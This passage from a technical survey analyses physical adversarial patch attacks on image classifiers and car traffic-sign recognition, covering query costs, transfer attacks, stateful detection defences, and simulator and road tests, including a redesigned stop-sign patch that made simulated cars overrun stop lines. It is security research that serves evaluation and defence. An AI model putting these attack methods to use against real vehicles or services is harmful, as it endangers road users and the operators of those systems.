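| ViT-B/16 | STROKE | 95.2 / 95.8 | 93.4 / 95.2 | 43.2 / 69.6 | 51.6 / 70.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | IMPACT | 85.6 / 88.4 | 92.8 / 95.0 | 18.4 / 30.6 | 30.2 / 48.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch-RS | 80.2 / 86.2 | 87.4 / 91.8 | 6.2 / 9.2 | 10.6 / 17.8 |

STROKE has the highest success rate in every setting except chosen labels on ResNet-50, where IMPACT leads. However, Gupta and colleagues measured only the STROKE rows themselves and copied the other figures from the IMPACT paper. They reran all three attacks under equal conditions in one setting, ResNet-50 with any wrong label, a 2% patch area and a limit of 10,000 queries. STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of pictures with 796 queries on average, IMPACT on 95.8% with 839, and Patch-RS on 92.4% with 1,557. STROKE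 needed only slightly fewer queries than IMPACT, but it took 0.22 seconds of computing time per picture against IMPACT's 22.53.

Individual pictures can also exceed STROKE's area limit, because it stops adding bars only when the average coverage over the whole batch reaches 1% or 2%. Pictures that fool the model early keep their few bars and lower the average, so the difficult ones can receive more. If half the batch had finished at 0.2% coverage, the rest could reach 1.8% before the average hit 1%. Patch-RS has to fit its patch into the same area in every picture, so the comparison favours STROKE on the pictures that are hardest to attack.

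Gupta and colleagues do not assume that anyone could apply the bars to a real object. In a preliminary test, they photographed altered pictures straight on with a phone from 20 centimetres away. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% on the image files to 46% on the photographs, and IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%. STROKE may have fallen below IMPACT because cameras lose details as fine as bars one or two pixels wide.

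The bars can get past defences built for other kinds of attack. STROKE in every case fooled two versions of ResNet-50 that had been hardened against faint changes. Against PatchGuard, a certified defence built for a single small patch, it succeeded on 55.2% of pictures but used an average of 4,817 queries.

### Time and money

The next table converts some of these counts into time and money. The rate of 30 queries per second was Google's limit for its vision service when Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019. The price of $2.40 per thousand queries is what Clarifai, another service, charged in 2018 after the first 2,500 queries, according to Ilyas and colleagues. The last column assumes that the attacker prints, mounts and photographs every candidate, at five minutes each, day and night.

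| Attack | Queries | At 30 per second | At $2.40 per 1,000 | At five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, any wrong label, ResNet-50 | 73 | 2 seconds | $0.18 | 6 hours |
| STROKE, any wrong label, ResNet-50, 2% area | 796 | 27 seconds | $2 | 3 days |
| Patch-RS, any wrong label, ResNet-50 | 2,808 | 94 seconds | $7 | 10 days |
| Evolution strategies, chosen label, with scores | 11,550 | 6 minutes | $28 | 40 days |
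| Patch-RS, chosen label, ResNet-50 | 30,290 | 17 minutes | $73 | 105 days |
| An example budget | 126,000 | 70 minutes | $302 | 438 days |
| Evolution strategies, chosen label, labels only | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $6,480 | 26 years |

An attacker who can upload image files can feasibly run even the attack here that needs the most queries. If each candidate had to be printed, 126,000 queries would take more than a year of nonstop work, or about three and a half years of eight-hour days. Attackers who use queries to design a printed sticker therefore nearly always search with image files and print only the result.

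Printed queries would also be less informative. Two photographs of the same print differ slightly, so a search that accepts or rejects tiny changes can accept one that did not help. Some attacks fail even before printing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that many of them compare pictures that differ by less than one step of an 8-bit image file, the format that real services expect.

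### Which systems an attacker can query

An attacker can also query photo apps, which often show only labels. Ilyas and colleagues mention Google Photos, which tags uploaded pictures without giving confidence scores. A social network's upload filter gives even less information, since the user learns only whether the picture was accepted.

An attacker can also target a device they own. Debenedetti and colleagues give the examples of a phone's authentication and a self-driving system, where hardware may protect the model but the owner can still observe its decisions. An attacker who can't query the intended victim's car can therefore buy the same model and get hard-label access. They can also show the test images on a screen in front of the camera instead of printing them. At one image per second, 126,000 queries would take 35 hours, and no service provider would be counting them. The final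 pattern would still need a printed test, because a screen, unlike a sticker, emits its own light.

Copying the model has a larger effect on the number of queries. An attacker who extracts the model, or finds that it is already public, needs no queries. Otherwise, the attacker can train a substitute on the target's answers. Ilyas and colleagues describe earlier work that attacked commercial prediction services from Google and Amazon in this way. In the Google case, the service's model was trained on small data sets such as handwritten digits. For a targeted attack on a model that recognizes 1,000 everyday objects, they estimate that earlier methods, including substitutes, need millions of queries. However, the attacker needs to train the substitute only once, and can then use it to build any number of patterns without further queries.

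### Transfer: no queries to the target

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target, but the attacker gets no feedback and so does not know whether the pattern works until someone deploys it. Ilyas and colleagues, who used queries and had access to the target's full scores, succeeded on over 99% of pictures.

Transfer is least reliable when the attacker wants a particular label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the pattern moves the target model away from the correct label in any direction. A targeted attack needs a direction that leads to the chosen label in both the surrogate and the target model, and with 1,000 labels there are many others the pattern could produce instead. An earlier attack on Clarifai's service, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, used several surrogates at once, and 18% of its targeted examples transferred.

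Patches that must work in any scene transfer even less well between models. Croce and colleagues used two standard gradient methods to build targeted universal patches on ResNet-50, then tested them on VGG-16. The patches from the two methods succeeded in 3.3% and 1.3% of cases respectively, compared with about 71% for patches of the same size built by querying VGG-16 directly.

These low figures come from 2020 or earlier, and methods have improved. *SMP-Attack* (2025) describes transfer attacks as a significant threat because they perform strongly on unseen models. Transfer also depends on how similar the two models are. Gupta and colleagues found moderate transfer between related convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and less between those networks and transformers. The patches in REAP also kept most of their strength across detectors, but those attacks didn't aim for a particular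 wrong label.

An attacker can also combine transfer with queries by building several patterns on surrogates and using a few queries to find out which of them works. If each pattern had an independent 18% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time. Real patterns from the same surrogates tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but testing ten finished prints takes an afternoon. A system that withstands query-based attacks because each query is slow may therefore still be vulnerable to this combined attack.

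### Defences that look for similar queries

All the query-based methods above send long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers seldom do. Stateful defences exploit this by keeping a compact record of past queries and raising an alarm when the similarity between a new query and the record exceeds a threshold. Some compare only queries from the same account. According to *AdvQDet* (2024), others, such as Blacklight, compare queries from all users, so opening a second account does not hide the series. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes another approach, which flags accounts that send many pictures on which the model's top two labels are almost tied, as attacks along the decision boundary do.

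Later evaluations, including *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues), found AdvQDet and the defence in *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) weaker than claimed. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models* lists the reported figures. AdvQDet raised its first alarm after about 3 queries, long before most of the attacks in this section would have made progress, and the *Query Provenance Analysis* defence after 17.8 against Square Attack. Both were claimed to reduce the success rate to 0%, even for an attack designed to avoid detection.

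False alarms are the main practical difficulty with stateful detection. *AdvQDet* notes that thresholds strict enough to catch most attacks tend to flag many harmless queries too. *Query Provenance Analysis* explains that harmless pictures sometimes resemble each other by chance, so its defence examines how whole groups of queries relate instead of comparing them in pairs. Stills from a security camera, for example, are harmless but look alike. The same would be true of a car's camera, which records dozens of nearly identical frames every second, so stateful detection suits an online service much better than a vehicle. It also cannot detect a transfer attack, which sends the target no series of queries.

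An operator can make queries expensive in a simpler way, by penalising the suspicious ones. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total count is the wrong measure for any system that filters harmful content, because a query that the filter blocks may lead to a suspended account. They define the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of one that the filter blocks. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

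In six hard-label attacks, about half or more of the queries would have been flagged. HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 would have been flagged. If one flagged query counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, that is equivalent to about 1.8 million ordinary queries. RayS, which had the lowest total, used 328 queries with 244 flagged, equivalent to about 244,000. A car doesn't flag queries, so its owner can fail as often as they like in a garage. An attacker who tests stickers on a public sign risks being noticed with every attempt.

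## How region, size, queries and robustness trade against one another

An attacker outdoors has to meet all of these limits at once, and relaxing one usually makes another easier to meet. For example, a larger sticker tends to work from more viewpoints, and an attacker with more queries can often find a smaller sticker that works. In *GRAPHITE*, Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) looked for attacks that combine a small mask chosen by software, a pattern that works under many viewing conditions, and hard-label access, then loosened the requirements and measured what changed.

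Their target was GTSRB-CNN, one of the two sign classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked. It distinguishes 43 types of sign, so there are 1,806 ways to pair a real sign with a false label.

### Size and robustness in one formula

GRAPHITE looks for the mask M and the change δ that minimise

λ‖M‖₀ − E[F(t(x + M·δ)) = y\*].

Here ‖M‖₀ is the number of pixels in the mask, F is the classifier, t is a random change of view and y\* is the label the attacker wants. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the classifier gives that label and 0 otherwise, so its average is the transform-robustness. λ sets how much robustness the attacker will give up for a smaller mask. With λ = 0.002, the attacker would remove a block of 16 pixels only if robustness fell by less than 3.2 percentage points.

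EOT, as Athalye and colleagues used it, averages the logarithm of the model's confidence, which a hard-label attacker cannot see. This formula only counts successes. Testing a single altered picture shows only whether the attack succeeded, but the attacker can tell whether a small change helped by comparing success rates over 100 simulated views. Measuring each rate takes 100 queries.

### Why nobody can simply compute the best mask

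A 20-by-20-pixel sign has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible masks, about 10¹²⁰, so trying them all is impossible. Feng and colleagues prove that finding the best mask is NP-complete, which means that a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

The proof uses one of these problems, set cover, which is to decide whether some k sets from a collection together contain every item on a list. An example is deciding whether k bus routes can serve every village in a district. Each square along one edge of a grid stands for a set. A mask scores 1 if its squares on that edge stand for at most k sets that together contain every item, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who could quickly find a mask that scores 1 could therefore quickly solve set cover.

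As written, the proof violates its own condition that enlarging a mask never lowers its score, because an extra square can raise the number of sets above k. The result still holds if the limit applies to the size of the mask instead. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases under any scoring rule, and it doesn't protect a road sign, because an attacker needs only a good mask rather than the best one.

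### Cutting the mask, then improving the pattern

Feng and colleagues first tried three simpler methods on 90 pairs of signs. All three removed pixels according to an estimated gradient.

| Method | Transform-robustness | Share of picture changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing hard-label attack, using one view | 1.5% | 24% | 920,000 |
| The same attack, required to work in 80% of views | 80.0% | 59% | 1.96 million |
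| Random changes that raise robustness directly | 97.9% | 97% | 5,500 |

The last method needs few queries and is robust, but it replaces nearly the whole sign. Once the pattern works in almost every view, small changes no longer affect the score, so the estimated gradient drops to zero and cannot be used to identify which pixels to remove.

GRAPHITE therefore chooses the mask first. It starts with a picture of the target sign laid over the real one, such as a 30 km/h sign covering a stop sign. To rank the small blocks of this picture by importance, it removes each one in turn, measures how far robustness falls, and puts the block back. It then uses a binary search to find how many of the least important blocks it can remove together. Finally, it tries removing the remaining blocks one at a time, and leaves a block out if the objective improves and robustness stays above a set minimum.

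In the second stage, called boosting, the mask stays fixed. The algorithm tries random changes to the pattern inside it and adjusts the pattern in the directions that raise robustness.

The number of queries is about

n|P| + n log₂|P| + n|L| + b,

where n is the number of simulated views, |P| the number of blocks, |L| the number left after the binary search, and b the boosting budget. The next table works this out for 400 blocks, of which 200 are left after the binary search, and a boosting budget of 20,000.

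| Step | 100 views | 10 views |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 400 blocks | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| Binary search, about 9 measurements | 900 | 90 |
| Try the remaining 200 blocks | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Boosting | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | about 81,000 | about 26,000 |

Cutting the views from 100 to 10 saves only two thirds of the queries, because the boosting budget stays the same. If the true robustness is 80%, it also raises the random error in the measurement from about 4 percentage points to 13, so the search can easily remove a block that matters. When Feng and colleagues varied the number of views from 10 to 100, more views gave smaller masks and higher robustness.

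### The measured trade-offs

The first three rows of the table are averages over all 1,806 pairs. The last row shows the result when the pattern may extend beyond the edge of the sign.

| Version | Queries | Transform-robustness | Share of picture changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 126,000 | 77.8% | 16.6% |
| Blocks in random order | 62,100 | 76.4% | 17.2% |
| Random order and one view | 572 | 19.9% | 11.0% |
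| Pattern not limited to the sign | 149,000 | 86.7% | 14.4% |

Leaving out the ranking halves the number of queries with almost no loss of quality. The order in which the algorithm tries the blocks matters little, because it keeps any block whose removal would do too much damage. An attack of this quality therefore needs far fewer than the often-quoted 126,000 queries.

With a single view, each measurement takes one query, and the mask can be smaller because the pattern has to work in only one view. Boosting has almost nothing left to improve, which probably explains why the total number of queries is so far below the 20,000 allowed for boosting. Feng and colleagues report that this version succeeds on 92.2% of pairs, but they count any pair with a robustness above zero as a success. On those pairs the pattern works in about 22% of views on average, so a passing car would probably read the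 sign correctly most of the time.

Letting the pattern extend beyond the sign improves robustness and size, but it takes more queries because there are more blocks. Much of the improvement probably comes from triangular signs, because a picture of a round or octagonal sign does not fit on them. In a sample of ten sign types, the standard version removed nothing from the mask in 14 of the 27 pairs that started from a triangular sign, and in three of those pairs the result never worked. The simulation turns the background together with the sign, as if both were printed on one flat board. The 86.7% would therefore apply to someone who fixes a larger board around the sign, but not to changes in the scenery behind it.

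Robustness and mask size vary widely between pairs. In the standard version, robustness has a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points, and the mask averages 170 pixels with a standard deviation of 122.

#### What access and shape are worth

Feng and colleagues also built a white-box version and tested it on 90 pairs from the same ten sign types. It reached 77.5% robustness while changing 8.8% of the picture. On those pairs, the hard-label version had to change about 17% of the picture for similar robustness, so knowing the gradient roughly halved the area needed.

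Letting the attack choose the shape of the area it alters mattered even more. A white-box attack confined to a square covering 6.9% of the picture, tried in the four corners and the centre, averaged 10.2% robustness. It exceeded 80% robustness on four pairs, while the white-box version of GRAPHITE did so on 84.

An attacker who doesn't need to print the perturbation can succeed more often with fewer pixels and queries. Croce and colleagues changed 150 scattered pixels in a 224-by-224 image and fooled VGG-16 every time, with 171 queries on average. Their square patch, with more than twice as many pixels, needed far more queries and succeeded less often. Scattered pixels would disappear in a photograph, however, so the square's lower success rate is partly due to its being limited to a shape that someone could print.

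### Tests on a real stop sign

For the field tests, Feng and colleagues printed stickers for a 30-inch American stop sign. They photographed the sign five times from each of 14 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 45°, and repeated this in three kinds of light. They also filmed it from a car on private ground and analysed every tenth frame. The table gives the share of pictures that received the attacker's label.

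| Attacker's label | Simulated views | Indoors, lights off | Indoors, lights on | Outdoors | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% of 40 frames |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% of 39 frames |
| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19% of 42 frames |

The main results cover only the first two attacks, which succeeded in 399 of 420 photographs. The classifier correctly identified the clean sign in at least 95.7% of photographs in each kind of light, so the stickers caused the errors. Together, the stickers covered only about as much area as a single square 9 to 10 inches wide, assuming the sign filled the picture.

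The third attack, reported in an appendix, looked as robust as the pedestrian one in simulation, but including it lowers the overall success rate to about 76% of 630 photographs. Feng and colleagues attribute its failures to a patch of pure blue. Their simulation changes brightness by raising each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power. This leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the blue looked the same in every simulated view, but printing and sunlight altered it in the photographs. When they darkened the outdoor photographs on a computer, the attack's success rate on them rose from 0% to 52.9%.

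The test setup gives other reasons for caution. The classifier shrinks every sign to 32 by 32 pixels, and all three attacks start from a stop sign. A separate detector, YOLOv3, found and cropped the sign before classification, and the researchers cropped some distant frames by hand. YOLOv3's standard training includes stop signs, so it presumably still recognised the altered sign as a stop sign when the classifier did not, and a car that relied on the detector's label might have stopped.

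A test on number plates came closer to attacking a finished product. It targeted OpenALPR, a program that reads plates from photographs, by placing a printed border around the plate. The attack needed only 12,950 queries on average because any misreading counted as success and the search used fewer simulated views. With the border, the program misread one plate in 82.5% of photographs and another in 67.5%, although it misread the second plate in 17.5% of photographs even without the border.

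### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Computing time is no obstacle, since one attack on a sign takes about ten minutes on a single graphics card, according to Feng and colleagues. Reproducing their results was harder. They published their code, but it and the paper left out details, so Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote their own version of the white-box attack for *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*.

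Measured robustness was 75.4% with the original kinds of simulated view, close to the published 77.5%, but fell to 55.0% with a different set of views. In a further test, robustness averaged 70% over all pairs without any added changes, 35% when the picture was brighter and 23% after a change of perspective. With several changes combined, the average was between 7% and 18%.

They also printed patches and attached them to a European stop sign in a laboratory. Lighting made little difference, but a small change in the camera's angle could decide whether the attack worked. They concluded that they could not reliably produce robust printed patches, even with expertise in both AI and security. Feng and colleagues used the hard-label version in their field tests, so this result does not refute them. The printed patches may have been unreliable because the white-box version keeps shrinking the mask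 until robustness is close to 80%, which leaves little margin when conditions differ from the simulation.

Success also depends on the classifier and its training data, so a high success rate on one trained network is a poor guide to the rate on another. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) ran their own white-box attack on three classifiers designed for signs and five general-purpose ones. They found that the general-purpose networks were usually harder to fool on image files, and concluded that new attacks need testing on more than the usual sign classifiers. When they filmed printed stop signs with a camera moving towards the signs, success ranged from 0% to 100% across six combinations of sign classifier and training data. The design that Feng and colleagues attacked gave the attacker's label in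 less than 5% of cases when trained on German signs.

### Fixing three limits and plotting the fourth

One attack can look better than another only because its designers relaxed a different limit. A tester can avoid this by fixing three of the four limits (region, size, queries and robustness) and plotting the success rate against the fourth. For a road sign, the tester might allow changes only on the sign's face, covering at most 10% of it, and count an attack as successful only if it works in 80% of simulated views. The plot would show the share of sign pairs on which the attack succeeds after 500, 5,000, 50,000 and 150,000 queries. The final measurement should use views that were not used in the search, because Hamon and Junklewitz found a large drop in the success rate on new views.

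Feng and colleagues plotted curves of this kind but did not hold the other limits fixed, so the curves show the direction of each trade-off without isolating the effect of size. Raising the maximum mask size from 2% to 20% of the picture increased robustness and reduced the number of queries. Requiring more robustness increased both the mask size and the number of queries.

Later work does this more strictly, although mostly with digital images. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes DevoPatch, a hard-label attack that pastes a rectangle from another image over the original and shrinks it for as long as the wrong label remains. It succeeded on every image against ResNet-152, so its results show how patch area depends on the number of queries with success rate held constant.

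| Queries, any wrong label | Patch area | Queries, chosen label | Patch area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 769 | 16.5% | 739 | 29.5% |
| 1,327 | 12.2% | 1,317 | 25.5% |
| 1,919 | 10.1% | 1,989 | 23.9% |
| 2,620 | 9.4% | 2,678 | 22.8% |
| 4,164 | 8.1% | 4,125 | 22.3% |

Additional queries soon do little to shrink the patch. For a chosen label, the last 1,400 or so queries reduced it by only half a percentage point, so an attacker limited to 10% of the picture would need a different method rather than more queries.

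*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* plots attack success against patch size for object detectors. Its attack, PatchBandit, starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls. On YOLOv5, the attack succeeded on 20% to 30% of images with a patch 40 pixels wide, 45% to 50% at 80 pixels, and 65% to 70% at 160 pixels. Faster R-CNN was easier to attack, with 50% to 60% success at 40 pixels. A separate test on YOLOv5 with the width fixed at 80 pixels gave a similar result, 48.2%.

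The query counts in the same paper show why testers need to define the unit. The median for YOLOv5 appears as both 1,079 and 49. Wherever the paper gives both counts for either of the two detectors, the larger is about 22 times the smaller, so the smaller probably counts rounds of 22 queries. The paper uses 49 to claim an advantage of more than three orders of magnitude over an earlier attack that took 110,000 queries, but with 1,079 the advantage is about a hundredfold.

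An attacker can also keep the pattern fixed and search for the best position. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tests each pattern on a grid of 112 by 112 positions. At the best position for each picture, one pattern fooled the model on 84% of pictures when it was 50 by 50 pixels and on 69% when it was 10 by 10. The smaller patch has a twenty-fifth of the area, but finding its best position can take up to 12,544 trials per picture.

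Tao, An and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, fix the patch at 4.79% of the picture and the budget at 50,000 queries for most of their tests. They count the pairs of classes on which an attack exceeds a given success rate, which shows weak results that an average would hide. On one classifier of everyday objects and animals, their attack exceeded 10% success on 60 of 90 pairs, 50% on 25 pairs and 90% on seven. GRAPHITE, with its masks cut down to the same size, exceeded those rates on 18 pairs, one pair and none, despite using more queries. GRAPHITE was at a disadvantage because it designs a pattern for one picture, while this test required the pattern to work on every picture of a class.

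Gupta and colleagues report STROKE's success at only two nominal areas and two query limits, whereas Croce and colleagues plot the full curve of success against queries for a fixed number of pixels. But none of these later studies requires an attack to meet a minimum robustness to transformations to count as successful, so their results cannot show how many queries a printable sticker would take.

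## Whether fooling the model changes what the vehicle does

The success rates of GRAPHITE, RP2 and most other attacks measure model-level success, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer on a picture or video frame. This matters on the road only if the complete product then shows or does the wrong thing, which is system-level success. The two rates can differ greatly because a car does not act on one frame at a time.

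### From detection to braking

In a conventional automated car, the detector passes its boxes to a tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames and fills in brief gaps. A planner chooses a path and speed from the tracked objects, and a controller turns that plan into steering, acceleration and braking. The car then moves, and the next frame shows the sign from a new position.

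A typical tracker begins to follow an object once the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops it only after R consecutive frames without a detection. In Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, H is 4 and R is 6. One tracker from the research literature has an R of 40. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames, each independently of the others, it has about a 5% chance (0.6⁶) of hiding the sign in six given consecutive frames. If it hides the sign in 90% of frames, the chance is 53% for six consecutive frames, but only 1.5% for 40.

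Braking sets a deadline. A car travelling at speed v that slows down at rate a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. A hiding attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is closer than this. After that the car overruns the line even if the detector finds the sign in every frame.

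The later stages do not always correct a detector's error. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated OpenPilot, the software that Sato and colleagues had attacked, together with automatic emergency braking, collision warnings and a driver's reactions. It found OpenPilot highly vulnerable to patches aimed at its cruise control and lane centring. The software often failed to detect the vehicle in front at close range, and even without an attack it braked hard only when very close to that vehicle.

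### Five attacks and no missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much an attack's success against a detector affects the vehicle's braking. For four detectors, they chose leading published stop-sign attacks: RP2, SIB (from *Seeing isn't Believing*) and FTE (from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*). They printed the altered signs at full size, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres away down to 4, recording how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

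A driving simulator then applied these rates. It gave the car the stop sign's true position but deleted that detection at random, as often as the real detector had missed the printed sign at the same distance. The car's other components were a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and conventional controllers, including one used in OpenPilot. Each attack had ten runs at 25 mph, ten at 30 mph and ten at 35 mph.

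| Attack | Detector | Model-level success | Runs in which the car passed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

In every case, the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the system had to detect the sign by the time the car was 15 metres away. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, often enough for the tracker to keep it.

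The model-level figures also overstate the attacks because they average over all nine distance ranges, including those where the detector could not find an unaltered sign either. YOLO v2 never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, yet RP2 is credited with a success rate of about 100% in each of the five ranges beyond that distance. Over the four nearer ranges the average is 35%, and between 10 and 20 metres YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The patch had an effect only in the last ten metres, when even a car at 25 mph could no longer stop.

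The finding of no violations applies only where the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, so the paper's later tests leave out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph.

### Designing the attack around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then changed two things about how the attacks were computed. The earlier attacks had used EOT with all sign sizes equally likely, but a car moving at constant speed records more frames with a small sign than with a large one, because a sign's width in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance. The number of frames in which the sign is about s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s², so a width of 30 pixels comes up four times as often as one of 60. The new version draws sizes in these proportions.

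The other change limits the sizes to the range that matters, from the car's minimum braking distance out to the point where the detector first begins to find a clean sign. The narrower range also makes the optimisation easier, because one pattern no longer has to work at every size.

The next table shows the effect on FTE against YOLO v5. Each figure is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

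| Distance | Clean sign | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 47.7% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 10.6% | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 1.3% | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 35 mph, the car passed the stop line in all ten runs with the redesigned patch and in none with the original. The new patch hardly works in the last 15 metres, but the car needs 20 metres to brake, so by then it can't stop in time. Across six combinations of attack and speed, the redesign raised the average violation rate from zero to about 70%, with individual rates between 10% and 100%. Each of the redesign's two changes alone raised the average to between 20% and 30%. The original attacks therefore failed largely because they worked at the wrong distances, and a tracker and planner offer little protection against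 an attacker who accounts for them.

The original attacks sometimes succeeded. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the unmodified FTE attack at 35 mph caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. However, the car then needs about 36 metres to stop, and beyond 35 metres YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in at most 25% of frames, so the car might have overrun a clean sign too. In a separate test with pedestrians, a printed T-shirt designed without considering the car's other components led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned one in 82%.

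These results all come from a simulator, with white-box access to the detector. The simulator also deleted detections independently, whereas real misses come in clusters because neighbouring frames show the sign from nearly the same position in the same light. A tracker is more likely to drop the sign when misses are clustered, so the simulation may underestimate the attacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 result as a main reason for testing on hardware with the whole control loop running.

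### Three attacks on four commercial cars

Several of the same researchers then tested the attacks on real cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They label them C1 to C4 and do not reveal which car each label refers to, but they name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The study appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

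The researchers had no access to the cars' models, so they used transfer attacks. They computed sticker patterns for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign with RP2, SIB and FTE, each on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. One car recognised both types of sign and the other three recognised one each, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination three times.

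An attack counted as successful if the dashboard did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. The speed limit timing is later because all three cars that read speed limits showed a new limit only once they were halfway past the sign.

| Car and sign | Combinations tested | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
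| C1, stop sign | 6 | 0 |
| C2, stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| C2, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C3, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4, speed limit | 6 | 0 |

The successful combinations were RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and SIB with YOLO v5, and each worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the papers that introduced the three attacks. In the original papers, RP2 transferred in only 18.9% of cases, so C2's stop-sign function was easier to fool than the academic models. FTE had transferred in 89.8% of cases and had fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations here.

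Poor reimplementation probably does not explain the failures. None of the three original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from those teams. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB exceeded its published rate.

The study's claim to cover "at least 33.2%" of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is less secure. The figure includes all sales of the five candidate brands, but the researchers tested only four cars, each from a different brand. Other models from the same brands may use different cameras or software.

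### Cars that store a sign

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory long after it is out of view. They parked each car, displayed a real sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had stood.

C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and C2's stop sign stayed on the display until that point. The researchers call the effect spatial memorisation, because the car stores the sign's type and location and clears the entry after passing that location. Ordinary trackers keep an object for at most three seconds, so a longer tracking time would not explain a memory of 60 seconds.

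Storing detected signs makes sense for drivers, since a lorry may block the view of a sign just before the car reaches it. It also makes a hiding attack harder, because once the detector has found the sign clearly at any point on the approach, hiding it later doesn't help the attacker. But it makes an appearing attack easier, because one convincing detection puts a false sign into the car's memory.

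### Hiding and appearing as formulas

This asymmetry can be written down by dividing the approach into n segments. Let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in segment i. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, so its system-level success rate is the product

S_hide = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. The chance of failing in segment i is 1 − fᵢ, so the chance of at least one success is

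S_appear = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

The table works both out for five segments with the same success rate in each.

| Success in each segment | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

A hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment therefore succeeds in only 59% of approaches, while an appearing attack that works 20% of the time succeeds in 67%. At equal rates per segment, hiding can never be easier than appearing, because it has to work in every segment and appearing has to work in only one.

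The right number of segments depends on how quickly a car stores a sign. If storing takes t seconds and the car travels at speed v, it covers vt metres in that time, and an approach of d metres offers d/(vt) opportunities. Wang and colleagues therefore raise each rate to the power d/(nvt), which lets them use measurements from segments of any length:

S_hide = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(d/(nvt)).

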